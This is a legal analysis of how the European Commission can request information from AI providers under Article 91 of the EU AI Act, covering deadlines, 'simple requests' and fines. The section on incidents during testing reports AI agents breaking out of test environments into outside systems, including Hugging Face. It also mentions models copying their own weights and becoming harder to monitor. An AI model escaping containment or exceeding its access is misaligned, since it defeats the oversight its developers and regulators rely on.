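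The AI Office can ask the provider of a genuine open-source model how it respects rightholders' copyright reservations and where it has published its summary of the training content. It can also ask about the licence and the provider's income from the model to check that the open-source exemption applies. If the exemption does not apply, the provider should have had the technical documentation all along.

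The exemption removes a duty to keep certain documents but does not mention Article 91, so the AI Office could still ask for the information those documents would have contained. It would have to explain why it needs that information. For an ordinary open model, test results might help show whether it carries systemic risk after all, but they would be of little use for questions about copyright.

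An open-source provider outside the EU may lawfully have no representative, in which case the AI Office has to write to it directly. This could be awkward with a loose group of volunteers, though the guidelines usually treat the coordinator of such a group as the provider.

### Companies that modify another company's model

Companies often train an existing model further for their own purposes, such as drafting contracts. The Act does not specify when this makes them providers, so the European Commission has supplied a test. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough measure, a change meets this test if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

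If the original model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, for example, the threshold for a modification is a third of that, or 2 × 10^24. When the company modifying the model cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the Act's systemic-risk threshold if the original model carries systemic risk, and otherwise a third of the 10^23 operations that mark a general-purpose model. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would come close to these amounts.

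Most companies that fine-tune a model are not providers, so the Commission cannot send them an Article 91 request about it. It would have to question the original provider, which may not know what its customers have done. A company that modifies a model enough to become a provider has to answer, but its documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need only cover the modification and the data used for it. If the original model carries systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

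When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's servers without holding the weights, it can be unclear whether the customer or the provider made the modification. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, but leave the question to be decided case by case.

### Incidents during testing

During 2026, models that several leading companies were testing internally got into outside organisations' computer systems. Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also found lawyers who doubted that the Act covers such incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, was the firmest. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the article, he said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent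 into service.

The wording of Article 2(8) supports Scannell, because it excludes research, testing and development activity on a model from the Act until the provider places the model on the market or puts it into service. The research exception in Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, also supports him. A recital adds that providers' duties should apply once the model is on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agent breaks out of a test has not supplied the model to anyone.

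Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, centred on the moment when a product reaches the market. He compared this with EU product liability law, under which manufacturers may have a defence if they did not intend a product to leave their hands. For AI, he said, it is an open question whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it.

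The Commission holds the opposite view, at least for models with systemic risk. It told Soares that providers of these models must assess and mitigate risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed Commission official was more cautious, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

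These two statements rest on different arguments, and the one based on the model's whole lifecycle is stronger. Under the Act's recitals, providers should manage systemic risk and, where appropriate, maintain cybersecurity throughout the model's lifecycle. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before training ends. That duty would make little sense if nothing before release could fall under the Act. The Commission also warned in its guidelines that companies outside the Code might receive more information requests "throughout the entire model lifecycle", so in 2025 it evidently expected to send some before release.

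The Code of Practice also covers the period before a model reaches the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, quotes its commitment to manage risks during development. Signatories also commit to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, so the AI Office can reasonably ask whether they kept these commitments. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2(8) excludes. Meta, which did not sign, could make that argument more easily.

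The official's argument from effects has less support in the text. No provision on general-purpose models applies the Act to an unreleased model on the ground that it caused harm in the EU. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. An unplanned break-in fits this definition poorly. The Commission would have a better case if the company had knowingly connected the agent to outside systems as part of the test.

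Whether a request can cover a test version may depend on which pre-training run it came from. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. This broad definition gives older models extra time, but it can also bring test versions within the Act. If a test version comes from the same run as a product already on sale in the EU, the Commission can argue that the model is on the market and that Article 2(8) no longer applies. Soares reported that two OpenAI models powered the agent that broke into Hugging Face, so the AI Office would want to know which run each came from.

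A company may also have used the model internally for real work before releasing it. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that Article 2(8) covers only the time before any deployment, even to the company's own staff. A recital treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a model that helps a company's engineers write code can fall under the Act even though no customer has seen it. Pistillo concedes that the question is open, partly because the Act does not define what use "in the Union" means for a company whose engineers work elsewhere.

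The Commission has partly adopted this approach. Its guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. The recital exempts other purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Under Pistillo's narrow reading, Article 2(6) might protect a small model built to study deception but not a model that speeds up work on the next commercial release.

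These arguments do not cover every incident, because running a model only to test it is different from using it for work. Scannell is probably right about an experimental model that the company never releases or uses for anything but testing. The Commission has the better argument if another version of the model is already on the market or the company later releases the model. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the powers it needs. But when he mentioned restricting and recalling models, he spoke of those "placed on the EU market".

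The duty to report serious incidents can apply unevenly. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that it may not require companies to report future incidents.

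### When the Act's reach is itself in dispute

A provider might answer a request about a test by saying that the Commission must first show that the Act applies. The Commission would find this hard to do, because most of the relevant facts are in the company's files. The AI Office cannot know from outside which pre-training run a model came from, whether staff were already using it, or when the company decided to release it.

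Article 91 covers information necessary to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, and finding out whether a duty applied is part of that assessment. The General Court's standard in the Meta case, that the Commission could reasonably suppose the material would help, supports this reading. A request is therefore probably valid if the Commission has reasonable grounds to think that the Act may apply and its questions would help settle whether it does. No EU court has yet ruled on this under the AI Act. A company can answer the request and state in the same letter that it considers the incident outside the Act.

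OpenAI and Anthropic both offer other models in the EU, so they are providers regardless of the status of the models they were testing. The AI Office could also connect its questions to the models on sale, for instance by asking whether the weakness that let an agent out of a test environment also affects the protection of released models. Withdrawing the model would not prevent the AI Office from asking about earlier events, because the company's duties applied until then.

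The Commission has a weaker case for requesting information from a company that has never offered a model in the EU. It could ask whether the company has one on the market, but if the answer is no, the Commission has little basis for further questions under Article 91. A new laboratory training its first very large model for release in Europe would be harder to classify. The Commission expects it to give notice before training ends, although under Article 3(3) a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. A court would have to decide whether "provider" includes a company that is about to become one, and the early notification rule suggests that it does.

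## Whether a "simple request" must be answered

Mätzler reported that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which makes it harder to tell what happens if a company does not reply. In several EU laws, a "simple request" is a letter that a company can ignore without risking a fine, although it does risk one if it answers falsely. The AI Act does not use the term, and it allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with a request. The Commission does not appear to have published an explanation for the title.

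### Where the phrase comes from

The term "simple request" comes from competition law. Under Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission may require companies to provide information "by simple request or by decision". A simple request is a letter, while a decision is a formal legal act that binds the company.

A simple request and a decision must both contain the same basic details as an Article 91 request. Both must also mention the fines for incorrect or misleading information, but only a decision must mention the fines for not answering and indicate or impose daily penalty payments (EUR-Lex, 2009).

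The Commission often sends simple requests to companies that it is not investigating. If a company does not reply or answers incompletely, the Commission can ask again by decision.

In June 2023, during an antitrust investigation, the Commission searched the premises of several companies in the synthetic turf sector and later sent one of them, Eurofield, a simple request. The case ended with the first antitrust fine for an incomplete reply, according to HSF Kramer's *EC first fine for incomplete reply to request for information* (2025). The Commission based the fine on Article 23(1)(b) of Regulation 1/2003, which applies only to requests by decision, so it must have followed its simple request with a binding one before fining Eurofield.

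Two EU laws from 2022 also let the Commission seek information either by simple request or by decision. Article 67 of the Digital Services Act covers very large online platforms and search engines. Under that Act's rules on fines, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, a false answer to either kind of request can be fined, but a failure to answer can be fined only if the request was made by decision. Article 21 of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest "gatekeeper" platforms, also lets the Commission use either kind of request to require access to a company's data and algorithms, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* sets out.

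The table gives the maximum penalties, as shares of the company's annual turnover or, for daily payments, of its average daily turnover.

| Law and form of request | No answer | Incomplete answer | Incorrect or misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law, simple request | No fine | No fine | 1% |
| Competition law, decision | 1%, plus 5% a day | 1%, plus 5% a day | 1%, plus 5% a day |
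| Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, simple request | No fine | 1% | 1% |
| Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, decision | 1%, plus 5% a day | 1%, plus 5% a day | 1%, plus 5% a day |

The daily payments are meant to make the company answer, and they run from a date the Commission sets. Unlike competition law, the 2022 laws allow a fine for an incomplete answer even to a simple request. But under all three laws, a company that does not answer a simple request pays nothing until the Commission has asked again by decision.

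### The single form of request in the AI Act

Article 91 describes only one kind of request. In the text on the European Commission's help desk, the Commission "may request" documents or information, and a single list sets out what "the request for information" must contain. Under paragraph 5, the provider or its representative "shall supply the information requested".

Under Article 101(1)(b), the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information" under Article 91. The same point covers supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, with the same maximum fine (European Commission, *Article 101*).

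The list of what a request must contain in Article 91 is almost the same as the one for a simple request in Regulation 1/2003, with the word "incomplete" added to the warning about fines. It omits everything that a decision would add, including the warning about not replying. The drafters seem to have combined the contents of a simple request with a penalty for not replying, which the older laws reserve for decisions. This mismatch makes it uncertain whether the August letters must be answered.

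A single form of request is not unusual in itself. *Chapter II Infringement Procedure*, part of a 2007 regulation on medicines, lets the Commission request explanations and documents from a company that holds a marketing authorisation. It provides for only one kind of request, which must include a warning about fines. But that regulation applies when the Commission already alleges an infringement, which an Article 91 request does not require.

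On the one-step reading of the August letters, a provider risks a fine if it ignores the first letter. On the two-step reading, it risks a fine only if it also ignores a further request.

### The one-step reading

The argument for the one-step reading has four premises:

1. Article 91 creates only one kind of request.
2. The August letters were requests under Article 91.
3. Article 101(1)(b) allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request.
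4. A provider that has not answered when the time limit expires has failed to comply.

If all four are true, the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring the August letter, whatever title the letter carried.

The first and third premises come almost directly from the text. The second relies on Virkkunen's statement that the Commission had used its new powers. A recipient can check that premise against the legal basis stated in the letter. If the letter did not invoke Article 91, it would be an informal inquiry, and a provider could ignore it without breaching that article.

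The fourth premise is also hard to dispute. Article 101(1)(b) mentions false and incomplete answers separately, so "failed to comply" must cover something else, most obviously giving no answer. The two-step reading is compatible with this only if those words are limited to a special, binding kind of request, which Article 91 does not describe.

The words "shall supply" in Article 91 do not by themselves establish that a provider can be fined for not answering a request. Article 18(4) of Regulation 1/2003 also provides that a company's owners or authorised representatives "shall supply the information requested", and it applies to simple requests, which a company can leave unanswered without being fined. That provision mainly determines who answers for the company. The first sentence of Article 91(5) is somewhat stronger because it places the duty on the provider itself, but a legal duty can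 exist without a fine, and the fine comes from Article 101.

Virkkunen said earlier that requests would "become mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Her remark fits this reading, but she was answering a question about the AI Office's capacity, not about what would happen if a first letter went unanswered. The help desk's summary of Article 101 mentions fines for providers that "do not properly provide requested information or documents", but the Commission says its summaries are not legally binding.

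*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) offers the clearest support in legal commentary. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, wrote in May that providers that fail to respond to an Article 91 request face fines under Article 101, and he did not mention a second request. This follows the text of the Act. But he also gives a lower ceiling for such fines that does not appear in Article 101, so his article is not a reliable guide to the details.

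The main weakness of the one-step reading is that the only fines Article 91(4) requires the letter to mention are those for false or incomplete answers. This is odd if a provider can also be fined for not answering a single letter. A provider could argue that it saw no warning about silence and concluded that it did not have to reply. This would probably not avoid a fine, because the Act is public and Article 101 is clear, but it could help persuade a court to keep the fine small, particularly if the letter was also labelled a simple request.

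### The two-step reading

The two-step reading accepts that the Act contains only one kind of request. It relies on what the Commission did with its power, and its premises are different:

1. In EU law, a simple request is one that carries no fine for silence.
2. The Commission knew this when it chose the title of the August letters.
3. The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider but does not oblige it to, so the Commission may decide to ask twice before it does.
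4. A provider that relied on the ordinary meaning of the title should not have to pay a fine for doing so.

It follows that a provider risks a fine for silence only after a second request that makes the consequence clear.

Euractiv reported on 26 August, in the same article as its interview with Virkkunen, that companies are legally obliged to provide the information that the Commission formally requests. It also reported that if a request goes unanswered, the Commission can escalate by issuing another, after which the company faces a fine for failing to reply. These statements are compatible if companies must answer the first request but risk a fine only from the second.

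Euractiv did not attribute this explanation to Virkkunen or anyone else. It may have come from the Commission, which would make it good evidence of how the AI Office plans to proceed. But the same sequence applies under the Digital Services Act, and the reporter may have assumed that the AI Act does the same.

The first two premises are strong. The Commission has been sending simple requests in competition cases for more than twenty years, and it enforces both of the 2022 laws that use the term. Its officials very likely had those laws in mind when they chose the title. They may have reused a template from another department, but the term would have had its usual meaning there too.

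The third premise is also correct. Under Article 101 the Commission "may impose" a fine, and it must consider proportionality when setting the amount. A regulator that has never used a power has good reason to send a reminder first, especially when its letter went to companies not yet in regular contact with it. Some of them may have been unsure whether the Act applied to them.

The fourth premise is the weakest. EU courts protect a company that relied on an authority's precise and unconditional assurances, but a letter's title alone hardly meets that standard. The rest of the letter would matter more. If the Commission explained there that it would send a further request before fining anyone for not replying, a provider could rely on that. If it warned of fines for failing to comply with the request, the title would offer no protection.

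The procedural regulation, which the European Commission adopted a month before it sent the letters, never mentions a simple request. Its rules on limitation periods, the time within which the Commission can impose a fine, refer only to "requests for documentation or other information". The absence of two separate forms of request gives the one-step reading some support, but not much, because the regulation is based on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. These allow the Commission to make detailed rules on evaluating models and on proceedings that may end in a fine, and Article 91 contains no similar provision.

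The regulation lends some support to the two-step reading because it has the Commission request access to models by decision, although the Act mentions only a request. The Commission evidently believes that a request under the Act can take the form of a decision. It could therefore make a second request under Article 91 by decision, even though that article does not mention decisions.

A second request would be less powerful than its equivalent in competition law. Under Regulation 1/2003, a decision allows the Commission to impose daily penalty payments. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules on setting penalty amounts, but it does not give the Commission the power to impose one. The reference is probably left over from another law or an earlier draft. A second request under Article 91 would mainly remove any doubt that the provider knew it had to answer.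 The form of the request may also affect whether the provider can challenge it in court.

Legal commentary gives little direct support to the two-step reading. The description of Article 91 in JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's article from 2024, mentions fines for supplying incorrect information, which matches the warning in paragraph 4. The article predates the letters by two years, so it could not have addressed their title.

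The one-step reading fits the Act better, because the two-step reading depends on a distinction that the legislators left out. But the Commission will probably act in line with the two-step reading. Fining a provider for not answering a first letter titled "simple request" would give the provider an easy argument in court, which the Commission can avoid by writing again.

The Commission's later conduct has not tested either reading. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information about their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These look like follow-up questions to companies that had already been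 answering. The Commission has not announced a second request of the kind Euractiv described, which would go to a company that had not replied.

### A worked example

Suppose two providers receive the same simple request, which asks how many employees can copy their model's weights. The first never replies. The second replies on time that only ten engineers can, although its managers know the real number is several hundred.

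On the one-step reading, a provider that has not replied when the time limit expires has failed to comply. The Commission can then start the procedure for a fine without writing to the provider again, but it would have to show that the failure to reply was intentional or negligent. It might be unable to show this if the request went to an abandoned email address.

On the two-step reading, the silent provider does not yet risk a fine. The Commission sends a new request with a new time limit and a clear warning, and can fine the provider if it ignores this request too. If the provider answers the new request fully and correctly, it faces no fine for its earlier silence.

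Under either reading, the Commission can immediately seek a fine against the provider that lied, because its answer was incorrect and its managers knew it. Even in competition law, a false answer to a simple request can lead to a fine, so the letter's title does not protect the provider.

Under the two-step reading, a company that answers nine questions out of ten could risk an immediate fine, because Article 91(4) requires a warning about incomplete answers, while a company that ignores the request would get another chance to answer. The Digital Services Act has the same anomaly. A provider that cannot answer everything in time should therefore tell the Commission what is missing and why, rather than send a partial reply that looks complete.

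Even if the two-step reading is right, a provider takes a legal risk by not replying. Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary when it uses its powers. If the August letter asked for the technical file, a silent provider without the open-source exemption may also have breached its Article 53 duty to supply that file on request. The Commission can fine that breach under Article 101(1)(a), which does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions. Silence may also give the AI Office grounds to evaluate the model under Article 92.

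## How the deadline for an answer is set and counted

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission sets in each request for information the period the provider has to answer. The Act does not fix a number of days, so two companies that receive requests on the same day may have different deadlines.

The response periods set in the August letters do not appear to be public, and there are no public reports of extensions or late answers. Neither Euractiv's initial report on the requests nor the agency report that Inside IT published in October mentioned a deadline. Most of the deadlines have probably passed, since even a three-month period starting on 24 August would have ended in late November.

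*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who told Bloomberg that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg published its report on Friday 4 December, so both companies had replied by then. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, which would mean they replied within about nine weeks. If the letters went out on 24 August, the companies may have taken up to fifteen weeks. The deadline cannot be inferred from either figure, because a company can answer early and the Commission can grant extra time. It is also unclear whether the replies cover the additional questions about safety incidents that Uuk reported in late November.

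The detailed rules on deadlines are in the procedural regulation. They may not apply to information requests, but they are the best available guide to how the Commission will handle those requests.

### How long the Commission must allow

Under Article 13(1) of the European Commission's procedural regulation, the Commission must consider all the relevant facts, the law and the interests of everyone concerned when it sets a time limit. These interests include, in particular, the right to be heard and the speed of the investigation.

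The right to be heard matters most once the Commission has accused a company of something. A company that receives an information request has a more practical need for enough time to find the documents and check its answer, because it risks a fine if the answer is wrong. The Commission also benefits from allowing this time, since a rushed answer is less reliable.

A reasonable period therefore depends on the question. A provider should already have an up-to-date technical file, so a few days may be enough to send it. A new description of how the company protects its models against theft takes longer, because someone has to interview the engineers and have lawyers check the text. The Commission could justify a short period even for difficult questions if they concern a recent break-in and the weakness may still exist. It could also set an early deadline for the urgent questions in a letter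 and a later one for the rest.

The 21-day minimum in Article 7(2) of the procedural regulation applies to a provider's written reply to preliminary findings, the Commission's statement of its case before a fine. It does not apply to information requests, so a company given ten days to answer one cannot rely on it and would have to argue that ten days is too short for those particular questions. The regulation sets short periods elsewhere too. For example, a company has one week to object when the Commission intends to disclose information the company considers confidential.

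### Extensions

Under Article 13(2), the Commission may extend a time limit if the provider asks before the limit expires and gives reasons. The Commission then assesses whether the provider has substantiated its request and whether the delay could harm the investigation. It does not have to agree, and the article sets no maximum length for an extension.

A company asking for an extension has a stronger case if it identifies the questions that need more time and explains why. For instance, it may have to reconstruct records of a training run from an old storage system, or wait for a supplier to confirm where a dataset came from. It can also offer to answer the other questions on time, which reduces any harm to the investigation. A request that mentions only the length of the questionnaire or the summer holidays is unlikely to persuade the Commission.

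A provider would find it harder to justify an extension for documents it should already have. A company that asks for six more weeks to write its copyright policy also admits to the AI Office that it does not have one.

The regulation does not suspend the deadline while the Commission considers a request for an extension, or set a time limit for the Commission's decision. A company that asks on the last afternoon may have no reply when the deadline expires at midnight. It should therefore ask early, keep preparing its answer, and get any extension in writing with a new date.

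### Counting the days

If the letter gives a calendar date for the answer, there is little to count. If it gives a number of days, Article 12(1) of the procedural regulation refers to Council Regulation 1182/71, which has governed the calculation of time limits in EU law since 1971. Its rules for a period expressed in days are:

- The day of the event that starts the period, such as the receipt of a letter, does not count.
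- Weekends and public holidays count like any other day, unless the period is expressed in working days.
- The period ends at midnight at the end of its last day.
- If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the period continues until the end of the next working day.
- A period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

The one change in Article 12(2) of the procedural regulation is that the period starts on the next working day after the event, whereas under the 1971 rules it can start on a Saturday.

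In an invented example, a provider receives a request on Monday 24 August 2026 and has 20 days from receipt to answer. The day of receipt does not count, so the first day is Tuesday 25 August and the twentieth is Sunday 13 September. Because the last day is a Sunday, the provider has until the end of Monday 14 September. Regulation 1182/71 alone gives the same result because the day after receipt is a working day.

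The change in Article 12(2) matters for letters that arrive on a Friday, as the table shows for the same 20-day period.

| Letter received | Deadline under Regulation 1182/71 alone | Deadline with the later start in Article 12(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 21 August | Thursday 10 September | Monday 14 September |
| Monday 24 August | Monday 14 September | Monday 14 September |

With the later start, the period for the Friday letter begins on Monday 24 August. Its twentieth day is Saturday 12 September, so the period also ends on Monday 14 September.

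The wording of the period can make a larger difference. If the same Monday letter allowed twenty working days, the period would end on 21 September, a week later. A period of three weeks is less clear. Under the 1971 rules, it ends on the same day of the week as the day from which it runs, which could be the Monday the letter arrived or the Tuesday counting starts, so a careful company would use the Monday.

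Under Regulation 1182/71, the relevant public holidays are those of the member state or EU institution where the action takes place. For an answer sent to the Commission, the most natural reading is that the Commission's own holidays count. US Labor Day fell within the period in the example, on 7 September 2026, but would not have affected the deadline even if it had been the last day. The same applies to China's National Day holiday in early October, which could matter because Inside IT reported that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. The Commission's offices usually close between Christmas Eve and New Year, so a period ending that week would normally run into January.

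The 1971 regulation does not specify which time zone determines midnight. Brussels time is the safest assumption. In September, midnight in Brussels is 3 p.m. in California.

It may also be unclear when the period started. The procedural regulation has a rule on when the Commission receives a document, but none on when a provider does. An email sent from Brussels at six in the evening in August arrives in Seoul at one the next morning, and a letter sent to a general company address may go unread for days. The Commission can avoid most disputes about this by giving the deadline as a calendar date. If it doesn't, the provider should record when the letter arrived and ask the AI Office to confirm the deadline.

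### When an answer counts as received

Article 14 of the European Commission's procedural regulation requires companies to send documents digitally, with at least one qualified electronic signature. This is the strictest type of electronic signature in EU law and has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It relies on a certificate from a supervised provider, which first checks the signatory's identity. A typed name or a scanned signature does not qualify. An American or Asian company may not have anyone with such a certificate, and obtaining one can take time. An authorised lawyer in the EU who already has a certificate could sign and submit the answer.

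Under Article 14(3), the Commission treats a digital document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement of receipt, so the date partly depends on how quickly its staff or systems respond. In the invented example, if the provider uploads its answer at ten in the evening on the deadline, Monday 14 September, and the Commission acknowledges it the next morning, the answer counts as received on Tuesday, one day late.

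The provider could reply that it supplied the information on Monday and that only the acknowledgement came late. Article 14 determines when the Commission receives a document, but it does not explicitly say that a provider misses its deadline if the acknowledgement arrives after it. The regulation requires the Commission to acknowledge replies to preliminary findings without delay, but has no such rule for other documents. A court would probably be reluctant to penalise a provider for the Commission's slowness, particularly if the provider had a record of the upload. The provider can avoid the dispute by sending its answer a day or two early.

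Under Article 14(5), the Commission treats a document as not received if any part of the file is unusable, if it contains malware, or if the Commission cannot verify the signature. It must then tell the sender without undue delay, hear the sender's views and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem. The regulation does not specify whether a corrected file keeps the original date. It should, as long as the company meets the new time limit, because otherwise a company that submitted a faulty file on the last day would be late however quickly it corrected the problem. This argument is weaker for a company that deliberately sent an empty file to gain time.

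The rule on malware could cause problems in cases like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the AI Office asks how an agent broke into another company's systems, a complete answer may include the code the agent wrote to do it. A virus scanner could block the file, and the Commission could then treat it as not received. The company should agree in advance on how to send such material and keep it separate from the main answer. Separate files are sensible in any case, because one damaged part can make a whole document count as not received.

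A company may submit documents on paper only in exceptional circumstances. If digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, it may use registered mail or, if that also fails, deliver them by hand. In both cases the documents count as received on the day they arrive at the address the Commission has published. A company would probably not qualify just because it considers paper safer for its security plans.

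### Whether these rules apply to information requests

Article 1 of the procedural regulation covers only model evaluations and fine proceedings, the two subjects of its legal basis. It does not mention Article 91, and an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the power on which it is based. On a strict reading, the regulation therefore does not apply to a company answering an ordinary information request. The preamble mentions Regulation 1182/71 only in connection with limitation periods.

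The wording of Articles 12 and 13 is much broader. Both apply to time limits under the AI Act as well as under the regulation itself, and the period the Commission sets in an Article 91 request is one of these. Article 13 also refers to "the proceedings or the investigation", which suggests that it covers more than formal proceedings. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission investigates largely by requesting information, and Article 5(2) confirms that it may use its powers at that stage.

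The two readings are closer than they seem, because the Commission can fine a company under Article 101 for not answering. To decide whether a company missed the deadline, the Commission has to know when the deadline passed. Rules on counting days can therefore form part of the arrangements for fine proceedings, even though the request comes before those proceedings. This argument is strongest for Article 12 and less convincing for the signature requirement in Article 14, which the Commission does not need to calculate a deadline.

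Most deadlines would be much the same whichever reading is correct. Regulation 1182/71 applies to EU legislation generally, so the basic method of counting would not change without the procedural regulation. The Commission could also extend a period it had set itself, and proportionality would still prevent it from demanding an answer in an impossibly short time. The main points that could change are the later start after a weekend and the rules on signatures and receipt.

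The Commission will probably apply the regulation to all its requests, since its staff would otherwise need two sets of rules. It would then struggle to deny a company the later start or the chance to request an extension, because EU courts generally hold an authority to the rules it has published for its own conduct. A company has a better chance of challenging the regulation's scope if the Commission uses Article 14 against it, for example by treating a complete answer sent on time as missing because it lacked a qualified signature.

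Until a court rules on this, a provider can follow whichever rule is stricter on each point. That means using the earlier of the possible deadlines, signing the answer with a qualified signature and sending it early enough to receive the acknowledgement before the period ends. If the request contains instructions on how to reply, those take precedence.

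## Fines for incomplete, incorrect or misleading answers

Under Article 101(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It had apparently not fined any provider under Article 101 by early December 2026, when it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The European Commission's practice in merger control is the best guide to how it will judge an incomplete, incorrect or misleading answer under the AI Act. Between 2017 and 2021 it fined Facebook, General Electric and the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich for giving it false information about takeovers.

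### How high a fine can go

The ceiling is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount of €15 million is the ceiling, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. It is 7.5% for a provider with a turnover of €200 million and 150% for a start-up with a turnover of €10 million.

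These figures are the maximum fines for one infringement, not forecasts. In the one merger case where the Commission's decision allows a direct comparison, the fine was about a twentieth of the maximum.

The "preceding financial year" is probably the year before the Commission's decision, not the year before the faulty answer. In the General Electric case, the Commission used the company's 2018 turnover for a false statement made in January 2017. For an AI company whose revenue doubles every year, the maximum fine would therefore rise considerably during the investigation.

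It is less clear whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group. The merger rules refer to the turnover of the "undertaking", which in EU competition law can include parent companies. In the European Commission's published text, Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers". A subsidiary that develops models for a large technology group could argue that the limit should be based on its own, much smaller turnover.

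### What makes an answer incorrect, incomplete or misleading

The Act does not define the three words, so their ordinary meaning is the starting point.

An incorrect answer states something untrue. Suppose the AI Office asks a company how much computing power it used to train a model, and the company reports 8 × 10^24 operations when its logs show 2 × 10^25. The false figure puts the model below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the company appears to have no duties under Article 55.

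An incomplete answer leaves out something the Commission asked for. If the AI Office requests a list of every serious incident since August 2025 and the company lists only three of the five, the answer is incomplete even if each entry is accurate.

An answer can be misleading even if it is literally true. For example, a company might write that outside experts tested its model before release but omit that they had one afternoon and saw only an earlier version.

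The categories overlap. The false computing figure is also misleading, and the short list of incidents misleads anyone who takes it to be complete. In merger control, incorrect or misleading information in a notification automatically counts as incomplete, according to the European Commission's decision against General Electric, *Commission Decision of 8.4.2019 imposing fines under Article 14(1)* (2019). Since Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all three categories, the category should matter mainly for how serious the Commission considers the infringement.

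Whether an answer is incomplete depends on the question, so a company that reads a vague question reasonably and answers it fully on that reading has a good defence. This gives the AI Office another reason to write precise requests. The fine for a plain omission can be small. In the synthetic turf case, the Commission fined Eurofield and its former parent a total of about €172,000, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025).

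Estimates need particular care because providers often have to estimate figures such as training compute. A company that notifies a merger must declare that it has labelled its estimates as estimates and that they are its best ones. Article 91 requires no such declaration, but a provider that labels its estimates and explains how it calculated them is in a much better position if a figure turns out to be wrong.

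Article 101(1)(b) may also cover what a company tells the AI Office informally. The provision refers first to failing to comply with an Article 91 request and then, after a comma, to supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Grammatically, the second part could cover any information, including documents that a company volunteers in a meeting. This reading could matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both handed over documents voluntarily before the requests.

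The narrower reading, which limits the fine to replies to requests, is more convincing. Article 91 requires the Commission to warn a provider about these fines in the request itself, and a company in an informal meeting gets no such warning. In the General Electric case, the Commission similarly treated the company's statements before the formal notification as context for the infringement but did not punish them separately. An inaccurate remark in a technical dialogue may therefore draw no fine by itself but still help to prove negligence if the company repeats it in a formal answer.

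### The three merger cases

In its 2014 notification form for the takeover of WhatsApp, Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. It repeated this in reply to an information request. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that this had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for two infringements and announced the fine in a press release, *Mergers* (2017).

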